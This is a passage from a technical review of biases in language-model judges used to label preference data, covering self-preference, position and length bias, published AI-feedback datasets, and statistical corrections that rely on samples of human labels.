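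The table gives accuracy on two sets of preference pairs and how often, on Natural Questions, a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. Each cell shows the figure before and after training.

| Judge | Trained with | UltraFeedback accuracy | PreferenceBench accuracy | Chose own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma, Qwen | 47.2% → 46.0% | 71.1% → 66.2% | 7.0% → 5.1% |
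| Gemma 2-9B | Llama, Qwen | 59.9% → 63.5% | 78.5% → 82.1% | 32.4% → 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama, Gemma | 62.3% → 64.8% | 82.4% → 85.3% | 63.5% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen 3B and 14B | 62.3% → 63.2% | 82.4% → 78.5% | 63.5% → 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen 3B and 7B | 65.3% → 68.8% | 86.6% → 87.5% | 48.2% → 38.1% |

Judges chose their own wrong answers less often in all five rows, though not on every dataset. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B chose its own wrong answers more often, with the rate rising from 21.4% to 31.1%. Accuracy mostly improved, but Llama's fell on both datasets shown here. Qwen2.5-7B's preference for its own wrong answers fell most when it trained with other Qwen models, so the benefit does not seem to depend on mixing families.

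The models wrote the wrong answers in this test before they were trained. A trained judge may reject them partly because it no longer writes that way, and it could still favour the answers it writes now. Training towards a group consensus may also make the judges more alike, which would leave a panel of them with fewer effective votes, although Liu and colleagues did not measure this. They tested only small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

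### Agreement with people

High agreement within a panel could mean that the judges recognise quality or that they have similar tastes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares these possibilities using 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored every answer. The first three numeric columns below show the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

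| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Very large panel and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.35 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.40 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.57 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but agreed with people only 58% as much. The figure was 66% on hallucinations and 88% on task quality, where judges could check whether an answer met the stated requirements.

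The last column is calculated by assuming that all pairs of judges are equally correlated and that every judge has the same correlation with people. Averaging k judges then multiplies a single judge's correlation with a person by the square root of the number of effective votes, calculated here from the correlation between the judges' scores. The number of effective votes has a ceiling, so the panel's agreement with people does too. On linguistic acceptability, an unlimited number of such judges would match a person's scores only about as well as one other person does, while a large group of people would reach a correlation of about 0.60. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that larger ensembles move towards what the judges have in common rather than towards human opinion.

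The gap was wider when judges and people chose the better of two answers giving health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Kappa was 0.445 between judges but 0.128 between judges and people. The judges may perform worse in these languages than in English, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere. But keeping only the pairs on which such judges agree would select for their shared preferences as well as for clearer differences in quality.

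## What published AI-feedback datasets did

The best-documented AI-feedback datasets each used a single judge, although much of the research on judges involves panels. The datasets differ in who wrote the responses, whether the judge compared or scored them, and how its output was converted into preference pairs. Their papers describe these choices in detail but seldom report testing them one at a time.

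### Comparing two responses

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, was an influential early use of AI feedback. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the model being trained writes two responses to a prompt, and an AI evaluator picks the better one. Lee and colleagues point out that the reward model was trained on a mixture of human and AI preferences, and that the project did not compare the two directly. The project's results therefore can't show how well the AI labels worked alone.

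Lee and colleagues made that comparison in 2023, using pairs that people had already labelled. Google's PaLM 2 models judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. The table shows their results for summaries. The last two columns show how often people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's.

| Size of judge | Same slot chosen in both orders | Agreement with people | Trained model preferred | After adjusting for length |
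|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | 78.0% | 71% | 59% |
| Small | 21% | 73.8% | Not trained | Not trained |
| Extra small | 56% | 62.7% | 68% | 59% |

When the judges chose the same slot twice, the large judge nearly always chose the first slot and the two smaller judges nearly always chose the second.

Position bias may explain much of the extra-small judge's low agreement with people. If the averaged label agrees with people half the time on pairs where the judge picks the same slot in both orders, the extra-small judge must agree with them on about 79% of the remaining pairs and the large judge on about 84%. Both estimates are likely too high, because averaging probably does better than chance on the same-slot pairs.

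A model trained on labels from the extra-small judge was still useful. But Lee and colleagues did not report training a model on labels from a single order, so we can't tell how much averaging across orders contributed.

Length accounted for about half of the advantage of the models trained on AI labels. It also accounted for about half of the advantage of a model trained on human labels, whose win rate fell from 73% to 61% after adjusting for length. On this task, training on human labels and training on the large judge's labels lengthened summaries by about the same amount, from an average of 132 characters for the starting model to 161 and 164 respectively.

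People preferred the language model trained with the less accurate of two reward models. That reward model was trained on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning, and it matched human preferences on 74.2% of held-out pairs. The other was trained on labels from a plain prompt and matched them on 77.9%.

### Scoring four responses together

Comparing pairs takes many calls when each prompt has several responses. Four responses form six pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes 12 calls. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues instead had GPT-4 score four responses together. They collected 63,967 prompts and drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a rationale.

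The researchers tried to make the scores more reliable in several ways. They defined each score in writing and showed GPT-4 the four responses together, which encouraged it to apply the same standard to all of them. The paper calls the other responses shown alongside each one a "reference", although they may be wrong. For honesty, the researchers chose prompts with reference answers, which make it easier to judge whether a response's confidence matches its accuracy.

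They also included models of different sizes from the same series, so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. This weakens the link between style and quality in the responses, but it does not stop the judge from scoring a response higher for its style.

Cui and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback together with human-labelled data, then tested them on four sets of human preferences. Average accuracy was 71.0% when UltraFeedback responses were scored by the mean of the four ratings and 69.9% when they were given a single overall score. Most of the difference came from one test set, where accuracy was 65.2% and 62.0%, respectively.

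GPT-4 gave the overall scores in separate prompts, each showing one response. The comparison therefore changed both the number of criteria and the number of responses the judge saw at once, and Cui and colleagues suggest that either could explain the gain.

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, later released a version of UltraFeedback that used the mean of the ratings to choose the winner in each pair. *Tulu 3* (2024) adopted a similar rule.

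### The judge prompt in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers also drew four responses to each prompt from a pool of models, and in some pairs one response came from the model they were training. GPT-4o rated the responses on the four aspects used in UltraFeedback.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the judge prompt for its own evaluations. The system prompt begins, "Your role is to evaluate text quality based on given criteria." The judge has to give a rating and a rationale for each text, and a later instruction reads, "The texts given are independent, and should be evaluated separately."

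This last instruction conflicts with one reason for putting the responses in a single prompt. Cui and colleagues thought that seeing all four would help GPT-4 apply a consistent standard, but under this instruction it is supposed to treat each response as if the others were absent. A judge could also follow the instruction and still score the first response more generously than the last.

The rest of the prompt contains the guideline for one aspect, the user's instruction and the four responses. The judge fills in a numbered section for each response. Each of the four aspects has its own template, so rating all four responses takes four calls, a third of the number needed to compare every pair in both orders.

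The developers then averaged each response's four ratings. They labeled the response with the highest average as chosen and picked the rejected response at random from those with lower averages. Suppose the averages are 4.75, 4.50, 4.25 and 2.00. The chosen response scores 4.75, but the rejected one could score 4.50, and one extra point for formatting on a single aspect would account for that gap.

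To choose a judge, the developers had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 with labels from Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with labels from GPT-4o. Models trained on labels from Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini scored in between. The developers chose GPT-4o partly because it was cheap and easy to use.

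The choice among these judges had little effect on benchmark scores. The labels could still be biased, because the judges may share the same biases and most benchmarks don't measure style or length.

A judge's preferences can also pass to the trained model without affecting its benchmark scores. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) tested Tülu on products for which its base model and its judge, GPT-4o, favoured different brands. Preference training moved Tülu's choices towards the brand GPT-4o favoured by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14), although the training data hardly mentioned brands. The researchers had to use a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data, so the brands it favoured may differ from the original judge's.

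The Tülu developers addressed length in the training method, by dividing each response's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the response. They report six settings of this version of direct preference optimisation with UltraFeedback as training data, and the average scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. They report only one setting of the ordinary version, which averaged 55.2. The comparison also doesn't measure how long the trained models' responses were.

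### A newer judge and wider gaps in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute reused Tülu's method for OLMo 2, then tried to modernise it for Olmo 3, the main recent example of an openly documented dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and updating the pool of models that wrote the responses. The table shows how a 7B development model performed after training on different versions of the data. The average covers nine benchmarks, including AlpacaEval.

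| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Pairs labelled by model size | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Judged pairs and size-labelled pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 |

Switching to the newer judge and models did not change the average. The developers suspect that the new pool was too good, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They then included responses from weaker models in every set, and used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one instead of picking it at random. In the earlier example, the 4.75 response would now always be paired with the 2.00 response.

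A wider score gap makes it less likely that position or formatting determines which of the two responses wins, but a bias can still determine which response gets the top score. If the judge rewards length, picking the highest and lowest scores will also tend to pair long responses with short ones.

When the judge and the pool changed, the AlpacaEval score rose by 12 points, but the average did not rise. The AlpacaEval gain may partly reflect preferences that its GPT-4 judge shares with GPT-4.1.

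In Olmo 3's preference data, chosen responses tended to be longer than rejected ones, both in pairs labelled by a judge and in pairs labelled by model size. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs labelled by model size. The developers therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

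This filter made the trained model's responses much shorter. It lowered scores on some benchmarks, especially in mathematics, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter responses in their informal tests. The model trained on filtered data also performed better after a later stage of reinforcement learning. The developers suggest that shorter responses made better use of the 8,000 tokens available during that stage.

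The filter limits the length difference in each pair, but not how often the longer response is chosen. If the chosen response were 90 tokens longer in most of the remaining pairs, training could still reward length. Reporting how often the chosen response was longer, before and after filtering, would show how much of the bias remained.

### The choices side by side

A judge labelled about half of the preference pairs for Olmo 3's chat models, and the other half were labelled according to model size, so the table lists the two halves separately. "None described" means that the paper mentions no debiasing step in its account of the labelling, though the developers may have used one.

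| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Judge and task | Order | Reference answer | Control of length or style | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Earlier models, in existing pairs | PaLM 2 compares two | Both orders, averaged | None | Adjusted results after training | Position bias, agreement with people, human ratings of trained models |
| UltraFeedback, 2023 | Four of 17 models | GPT-4 scores four | No swap described | For some prompts | Several sizes of model in a series | Accuracy of reward models |
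| Tülu 3, 2024 | Four models from a pool, or the model in training | GPT-4o scores four | No swap described | None described | Length-normalised training | Benchmarks for five judges |
| Olmo 3, judged pairs, 2025 | A newer pool with weak models added | GPT-4.1 scores several | No swap described | None described | 100-token limit in chat data | Benchmarks for each recipe |
| Olmo 3, size-labelled pairs, 2025 | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | No judge | Not needed | Not needed | 100-token limit in chat data | Benchmarks for each recipe |

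None of these projects reports comparing labels made with and without a length instruction, and only Lee and colleagues report a reversal rate. So for most of the procedures in the table, we know that developers used them but not whether they reduced bias. Developers usually keep the recipe with the best overall benchmark score, so a step can stay in even if it didn't help.

In October 2026, Google issued stricter advice for evaluating models with judges. It recommended repeating judgments, checking them against human decisions with a chance-corrected measure, and using at least two different models, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Developers could apply the same checks to preference labels.

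### Labelling by model size

In the size-labelled half of Olmo 3's data, a large model and a small model from the same series answer each prompt, and the large model's response is always labelled as better. This method uses no judge, so position bias cannot arise. The preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning models contained only such pairs, partly because few open reasoning models were available to form a varied pool.

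The method of preferring the larger model's response comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is very good. GPT-4o agreed with this size rule on 80.5% of pairs written by Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Models trained on either set of labels performed about equally well, except on AlpacaEval. In a separate test with a 7B OLMo 2 model, training on size-labelled pairs also worked as well as training on the judge-labelled OLMo 2 data.

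Agreement with GPT-4o doesn't show that the size labels are unbiased, because larger models often write the longer, more elaborate responses that judges favour. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how the rule can create a style bias without a judge. Let p_L and p_S be how often the large and the small model use some feature, such as bold type. If they use it independently, someone who sees only that feature can guess the label with accuracy:

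½ + ½|p_L − p_S|

If the large model uses bold type in 80% of its responses and the small one in 30%, bold type alone predicts the label 75% of the time. The labels' signed bias score for bold type is +0.50, even if bold type adds nothing to quality. Collecting more prompts does not reduce this score, because the same two models write every pair.

An average over the whole dataset can also conceal the bias. If the large model uses more bold type in mathematics and less in coding, the two differences may cancel out, but the trained model can still learn to use bold type in one subject and avoid it in the other.

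The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in the OLMo 2 data labeled by a judge. Pairs from two OLMo 2 models had almost no length bias, but a simple classifier could still distinguish chosen from rejected mathematics responses fairly well using only their formatting. For another pair of models, it distinguished them perfectly.

Curci and colleagues then kept the prompts from the OLMo 2 data and replaced the responses. The table shows how much training changed four models' average scores on seven benchmarks, in percentage points. The "one pair" column averages five separate experiments, each with a different pair of generators.

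| Model trained | Many generators, with a judge | One pair, by size | Similar generators pooled, by size | Nine generators, by benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The judged data did best for all four models, except that two of the five individual pairs slightly outperformed it for Mistral. Using nine generators without a judge closed only part of the gap for three of the models and did not help Mistral.

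The nine-generator data also used different models and a different labeling rule, which ranked the generators by benchmark score. The fourth column is a cleaner test of variety because it mixes mostly the same generators as the single pairs and still labels by size. Its gains over a single pair were at most 0.4 points, small enough to be due to chance. Much of the improvement with nine generators may therefore have come from the choice of models rather than their number.

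These results conflict with those for Olmo 3, where size-labelled pairs did as well as judged ones. The two projects trained different models on different prompts and used different amounts of data. Olmo 3's scores on two benchmarks stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 size-labelled pairs, while Curci and colleagues trained for 128,000 examples in every condition.

Olmo 3 did best with both kinds of pairs, but about two thirds of the gain over size labels alone came from a single reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard.

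The October 2026 study can't show how much the judge contributed, because its main comparison changed the judge and the generators together. Having a judge label responses from the same nine generators would separate the two effects.

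## Correcting judge labels with a sample of human labels

A sample of human labels supplies information that a judge's verdicts lack: whether the longer or better formatted response deserved to win.

### What verdicts alone leave open

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, from July 2026, proves that verdicts alone cannot separate a judge's length bias from a real advantage of longer answers. In the proof, each answer has a quality θ, and x is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one. The judge responds to θ + cx, where c is its length bias. Adding any number to the θ of every wordy answer and subtracting the same number from c leaves θ + cx the same for every answer, so the predicted verdicts do not change.

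A program can still output a value for c, but only by making an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. It then treats any preference that correlates with length as bias. The length term of +1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B depends on this assumption, which was true in that experiment because the researchers added empty clauses without regard to correctness.

Under those conditions the correction worked well. The task was to find the five fully correct answers in a set of 30, using only a judge's comparisons. For five biased judges, including GPT-4o-mini, correcting for length raised the share they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. A majority vote over both orders left the share at 61%, while a length correction raised it to 85%. Most of the stronger judges, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five without correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred terse answers,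 and the correction lowered its share from 93% to 87%.

In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people tended to rate longer summaries higher, so the correction removed real quality differences along with bias. The share of top summaries found fell from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

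### Shared content and trusted labels

A developer who controls how answers are written can measure the length bias c directly by giving the terse and wordy versions of an answer the same quality value. Quality then cancels when the judge compares the two versions, leaving only length bias and position bias. Swapping the order of the versions can separate these two biases.

The researchers measured how much worse the model fitted the verdicts when c moved up to 1 away from its best value. Without the shared quality, the fit did not change, even with 26 times as many comparisons. With the shared quality, the log-likelihood fell by 10.8 for 8 pairs of versions and by 172.7 for 40 pairs. A fall of 10.8 means that the observed verdicts were about 49,000 times as probable under the best value of c as under the worst value in that range.

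This design needs no human labels, but it measures the judge's response to only one kind of rewriting. For ordinary responses, the paper proposes a test with trusted labels, which can come from people or a strong judge. The developer applies the length correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the original ranking does.

In 6,000 runs for each number of labels, this test approved a harmful correction twice with five labels and never with ten or more. Because the runs covered only 60 sets of answers, the true share of sets with such an error could be as high as 6%. The test approved only 22% of useful corrections with five labels and 59% with 40.

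### A length correction fitted to correct labels

Labels can also determine how large the correction should be. The same paper had GPT-4o-mini judge all 419 LLMBar pairs in both orders, then fitted a regression to predict the correct label from the judge's score and the differences in length and formatting, and tested it on held-out pairs. On the Neighbor pairs, where the worse response is superficially attractive, agreement with the correct labels rose from 0.58 to 0.86. On the Natural pairs, which lack this feature, agreement barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93.

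The longer response is correct in only 13% of the Neighbor pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would score about 0.87. The gain on these pairs may come mainly from the regression learning that shorter responses are usually correct on this benchmark, which would not help on ordinary data.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by fitting probes, small classifiers that read a judge's internal activations, to human labels. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the verdicts of 50 open models agreed with people 45.6% of the time, averaged over both orders of each pair, while the probes reached 84.6%. A rule based only on length reached 80%. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% for probes fitted to shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained some information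 about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

Removing length bias did not recover that information. Deleting the direction in the activations that encoded length changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with people stayed the same.

They also compared several remedies using six judges, four benchmarks and 256 human labels:

| Method | Mean agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
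| Plain verdict | 56.8% |
| Both orders averaged | 60.0% |
| Prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position | 61.7% |
| Probe fitted to human labels | 68.2% |

The instruction helped somewhat, but it covered both length and position, so we can't tell which part mattered. The probe's advantage came almost entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where length predicts the correct label well. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, the probe did about as well as the methods that need fewer resources.

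Small models trained on the probe's labels also did better than those trained on the judge's verdicts. On LLMBar, a model with 1.5 billion parameters chose the correct response in 46.3% of test pairs after training on verdicts, 78.7% after training on probe labels and 82.5% after training on correct labels. But the test had only 80 pairs of the same adversarial kind, so a model that had learned only to prefer short text would have scored about as well.

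### Debiased preference optimisation

Instead of correcting each label, a developer can correct the training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for direct preference optimisation. Their method has five steps:

1. The judge labels a large set of pairs, and the developer computes the average training loss on those labels.
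2. The judge also labels a smaller set of pairs that people have labelled.
3. For each pair in the smaller set, the developer subtracts the loss under the human label from the loss under the judge's label.
4. The developer averages these differences and subtracts the average from the loss in step 1.
5. The model trains on the corrected loss, which the developer recomputes as the model changes.

Let m, the model's margin towards one response, be a constant times how much more training has raised that response's log-probability than the other's. The loss is −log σ(m) if the label favours that response and −log σ(−m) if it favours the other.

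Suppose every pair contains a long and a short response of equal quality. The judge picks the long one in 8,000 of 10,000 pairs. On another 1,000 pairs, the judge picks the long one 800 times and people pick it 500 times. For simplicity, assume the model's margin towards the long response is the same in every pair.

| Margin towards long responses | Loss on judge labels | Judge-label loss minus human-label loss | Corrected loss |
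|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.51 | −0.30 | 0.81 |
| 1.39 | 0.50 | −0.42 | 0.92 |

Training on the judge's labels alone would push the margin to 1.39, where the model would favour long responses by 4 to 1. The corrected loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where the model has no preference for length. The correction doesn't require anyone to identify length as the problem, because it uses every disagreement between the judge and people.

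When the judge and a person agree on a pair, the difference in step 3 is zero. When they disagree, subtracting the difference adds to the loss the model's margin in favour of the judge's choice, so training moves the model away from that choice. This added term has no lower limit, so a flexible model could keep reducing its loss by memorising the disagreements, especially with few human labels. Xia and colleagues avoid this in their proof by assuming bounded rewards, and their experiments make only one pass through the data.

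The human-labelled pairs may come from a different generator, as when a developer reuses a public dataset. The judge's errors on those responses may differ from its errors on the new ones, so step 4 uses a weighted average. For each response in a pair, the probability under the new generator is divided by the probability under the old one, and the pair's weight is the product of the two ratios. If both ratios are 1.1, the weight is 1.21.

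The researchers estimated these ratios with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart, and limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25. On summaries, weighting raised the trained model's win rate from 74.0% to 74.6%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Results with built-in biases

Xia and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, giving each judge a different bias. The sentiment judge chose the first response in close cases, the summary judge favoured longer text, and the dialogue judge favoured text that it could easily predict. The judges agreed with the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs.

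The target labels, which stood in for human labels, came from a sentiment classifier for the first task and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two. By default, 20% of each dataset had target labels, or about 1,000, 2,950 and 2,500 pairs respectively. The baseline was ordinary direct preference optimisation on the same mixture of target and judge labels. The last column shows the results of training with target labels for every pair.

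| Task and evaluator | Before preference training | Mixed labels | Debiased | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, classifier | 50.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.9% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 48.8% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 52.5% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

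The figures are win rates against the starting model for sentiment and against the datasets' own responses for the other tasks. The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between mixed labels and all target labels. The dialogue gains are small compared with their margins of error of about 1.9 points, which don't include variation between training runs.

The researchers also varied the number of target labels for summaries. Debiased training with about 1,480 target labels did about as well as ordinary training with about 4,430 in the mixture. With 740 target labels, the correction still gained 2.4 points as evaluated by Claude, but only 0.4 as evaluated by GPT-6 Luna.

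None of the main comparisons includes a model trained on the target labels alone. That baseline would show how much the judges' labels added, which may be little given how inaccurate the judges are. The main results also report win rates but not summary lengths, so they don't show whether the built-in length bias disappeared.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a similar correction for image generators performed competitively with training only on human labels, while using far fewer of them. The gains over ordinary training on synthetic labels were largest when those labels differed most from people's preferences.

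### Calibrating several judges at once

DIAL, which Cai and colleagues introduced in September 2026, ranks models by combining a panel of judges' verdicts with human comparisons. It first uses each judge's verdicts to estimate a score for each model and a position term for that judge. Removing the position terms leaves scores that depend only on the judges' preferences. DIAL then finds the ranking pattern the judges share and calibrates it to human choices.

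The simplest version uses the human labels to estimate only one number, which multiplies the shared scores. This number can stretch the gaps between models or reverse the whole ranking, but it can't otherwise change the order. If every judge overrates models that write long responses, the correction doesn't remove that error. This is a serious limitation because judges' mistakes are often correlated.

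An adaptive version also lets human comparisons change the shared scores. It minimises the loss on human comparisons plus λ times the loss on judge comparisons. A λ of zero uses only human labels, while a very large λ gives the simple version. DIAL chooses λ by estimating how well each value would predict a held-out human comparison.

Cai and colleagues also work out when the simple version beats human labels alone. With N models and n human comparisons, the expected excess loss from sampling error is about (N − 1)/(2n) for human labels alone and 1/(2n) for the simple version. The simple version also has an error Δ because the judges' shared ranking differs from people's, so it is better only if Δ is below (N − 2)/(2n). For 20 models, that threshold is 0.018 with 500 comparisons and 0.003 with 3,200. As human labels are added, the same shared bias can therefore make the simple version worse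 than human labels alone.

The researchers tested DIAL on more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. When the judges saw nearly all pairs in the same order, DIAL stayed accurate, while pooling their verdicts without position terms was much less accurate. On Chatbot Arena, both the simple and adaptive versions of DIAL ranked the models well even with few human comparisons. Human labels alone did not always give finite scores for all 20 models when there were fewer than 800 labels. With the judge data cut to 2,000 verdicts, adding human labels stopped improving the simple version but continued to improve the adaptive one.

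This is good evidence for ranking models with few human labels, but not yet for labelling preference data. The benchmarks had 20, 6 and 5 models, each with many comparisons. A preference dataset has thousands of responses, most of which appear in only one pair. A developer also can't determine from a model's overall score which of two responses to a particular prompt is better. The estimated position terms could still help correct individual verdicts.

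### How many human labels a judge can replace

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many human labels a developer can save by using cheap judge labels to estimate a model's average score. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, even with a huge number of judge labels.

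The correction has the same form as the corrected training loss. It takes the judge's average score on many responses and adds the average difference (true minus judge) on the few that have true labels. Its error depends on the correlation ρ between the true and judge scores. Even with unlimited judge labels, the correction reduces the number of true labels needed for a given error by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²).

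When the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so adding the judge's labels can at most double the effective number of true labels. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge grades 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the incorrect ones accurately. Of every 100 answers, the judge rejects 16 of the 80 correct ones and 16 of the 20 incorrect ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Here ρ² is about 0.26, and 1,000 true labels combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 1,360 true labels alone.

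The theorem assumes that each response is simply right or wrong, that the developer picks the responses to be given true labels uniformly at random, and that the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. An extension of the proof shows that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each true label could be worth up to four. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes-or-no judge scores, Dorner and colleagues found gains above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the gain on MMLU also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B.

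The factor of two does not directly apply to preference pairs. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer response, and the true figure is 50%. Any judge better than chance agrees with people more than 50% of the time, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The limit based on correlation still applies. If the judge is equally accurate whether people prefer the longer or the shorter response, each human label combined with judge labels is worth at most 1.07 human labels used alone when agreement is 63%, 1.56 when it is 80%, and 2.78 when it is 90%.

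These figures apply to averages, while training requires learning which responses are better across many prompts. Judge labels can help by covering prompts that people never labelled, and a developer may accept some bias in exchange for less noise, which the theorem does not allow. But the error bound that Xia and colleagues prove for their method has a term that only more human labels or a more accurate judge can reduce, however many judge labels are added.

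The developer also needs human labels for a random sample of pairs, or weights that account for how the pairs were chosen. Labelling only the pairs on which a judge reversed its verdict would measure the judge's errors on close pairs and apply them to all the others.

### Biases in the human labels

All these corrections treat human labels as correct, so they remove only the biases that people don't share. If people in the worked example had chosen the long response 60% of the time, the corrected loss would have been lowest at a margin of 0.41, and the trained model would have favoured long responses by 3 to 2. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies when poorly instructed crowdworkers replace the judge, because the crowdworkers' labels need correcting too.

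*BayesJudge* estimates each rater's pattern of errors alongside each judge's position bias. On SummEval, it found different patterns for experts and crowdworkers without being given data on which raters were which. But it assumes that raters usually report the right verdict, so it can't detect a preference for length that most of them share.

The paper also proves that forced choices hide ties. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, they may all have a real preference, or half may see no difference while the rest prefer A by 3 to 2. Both cases produce the same forced choices, but in the second, a correction would treat many arbitrary choices as evidence that the judge was wrong. Letting people declare a tie avoids this problem.

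Correcting labels towards one group's preferences may also fail to satisfy another group. Xia and colleagues tested a second method that estimates preference probabilities directly. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% when the judge was Claude, which had supplied the target labels, but the win rate fell from 67.7% to 67.0% when the judge was GPT-6 Luna. The same could happen with human raters whose tastes differ.

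Developers can test human raters for length bias the same way they test judges, by showing them terse and wordy versions of the same content, as Soumik did on a small scale for markdown. If raters show a clear preference, the developer has to decide whether it reflects something useful to readers before training a model to reproduce it.
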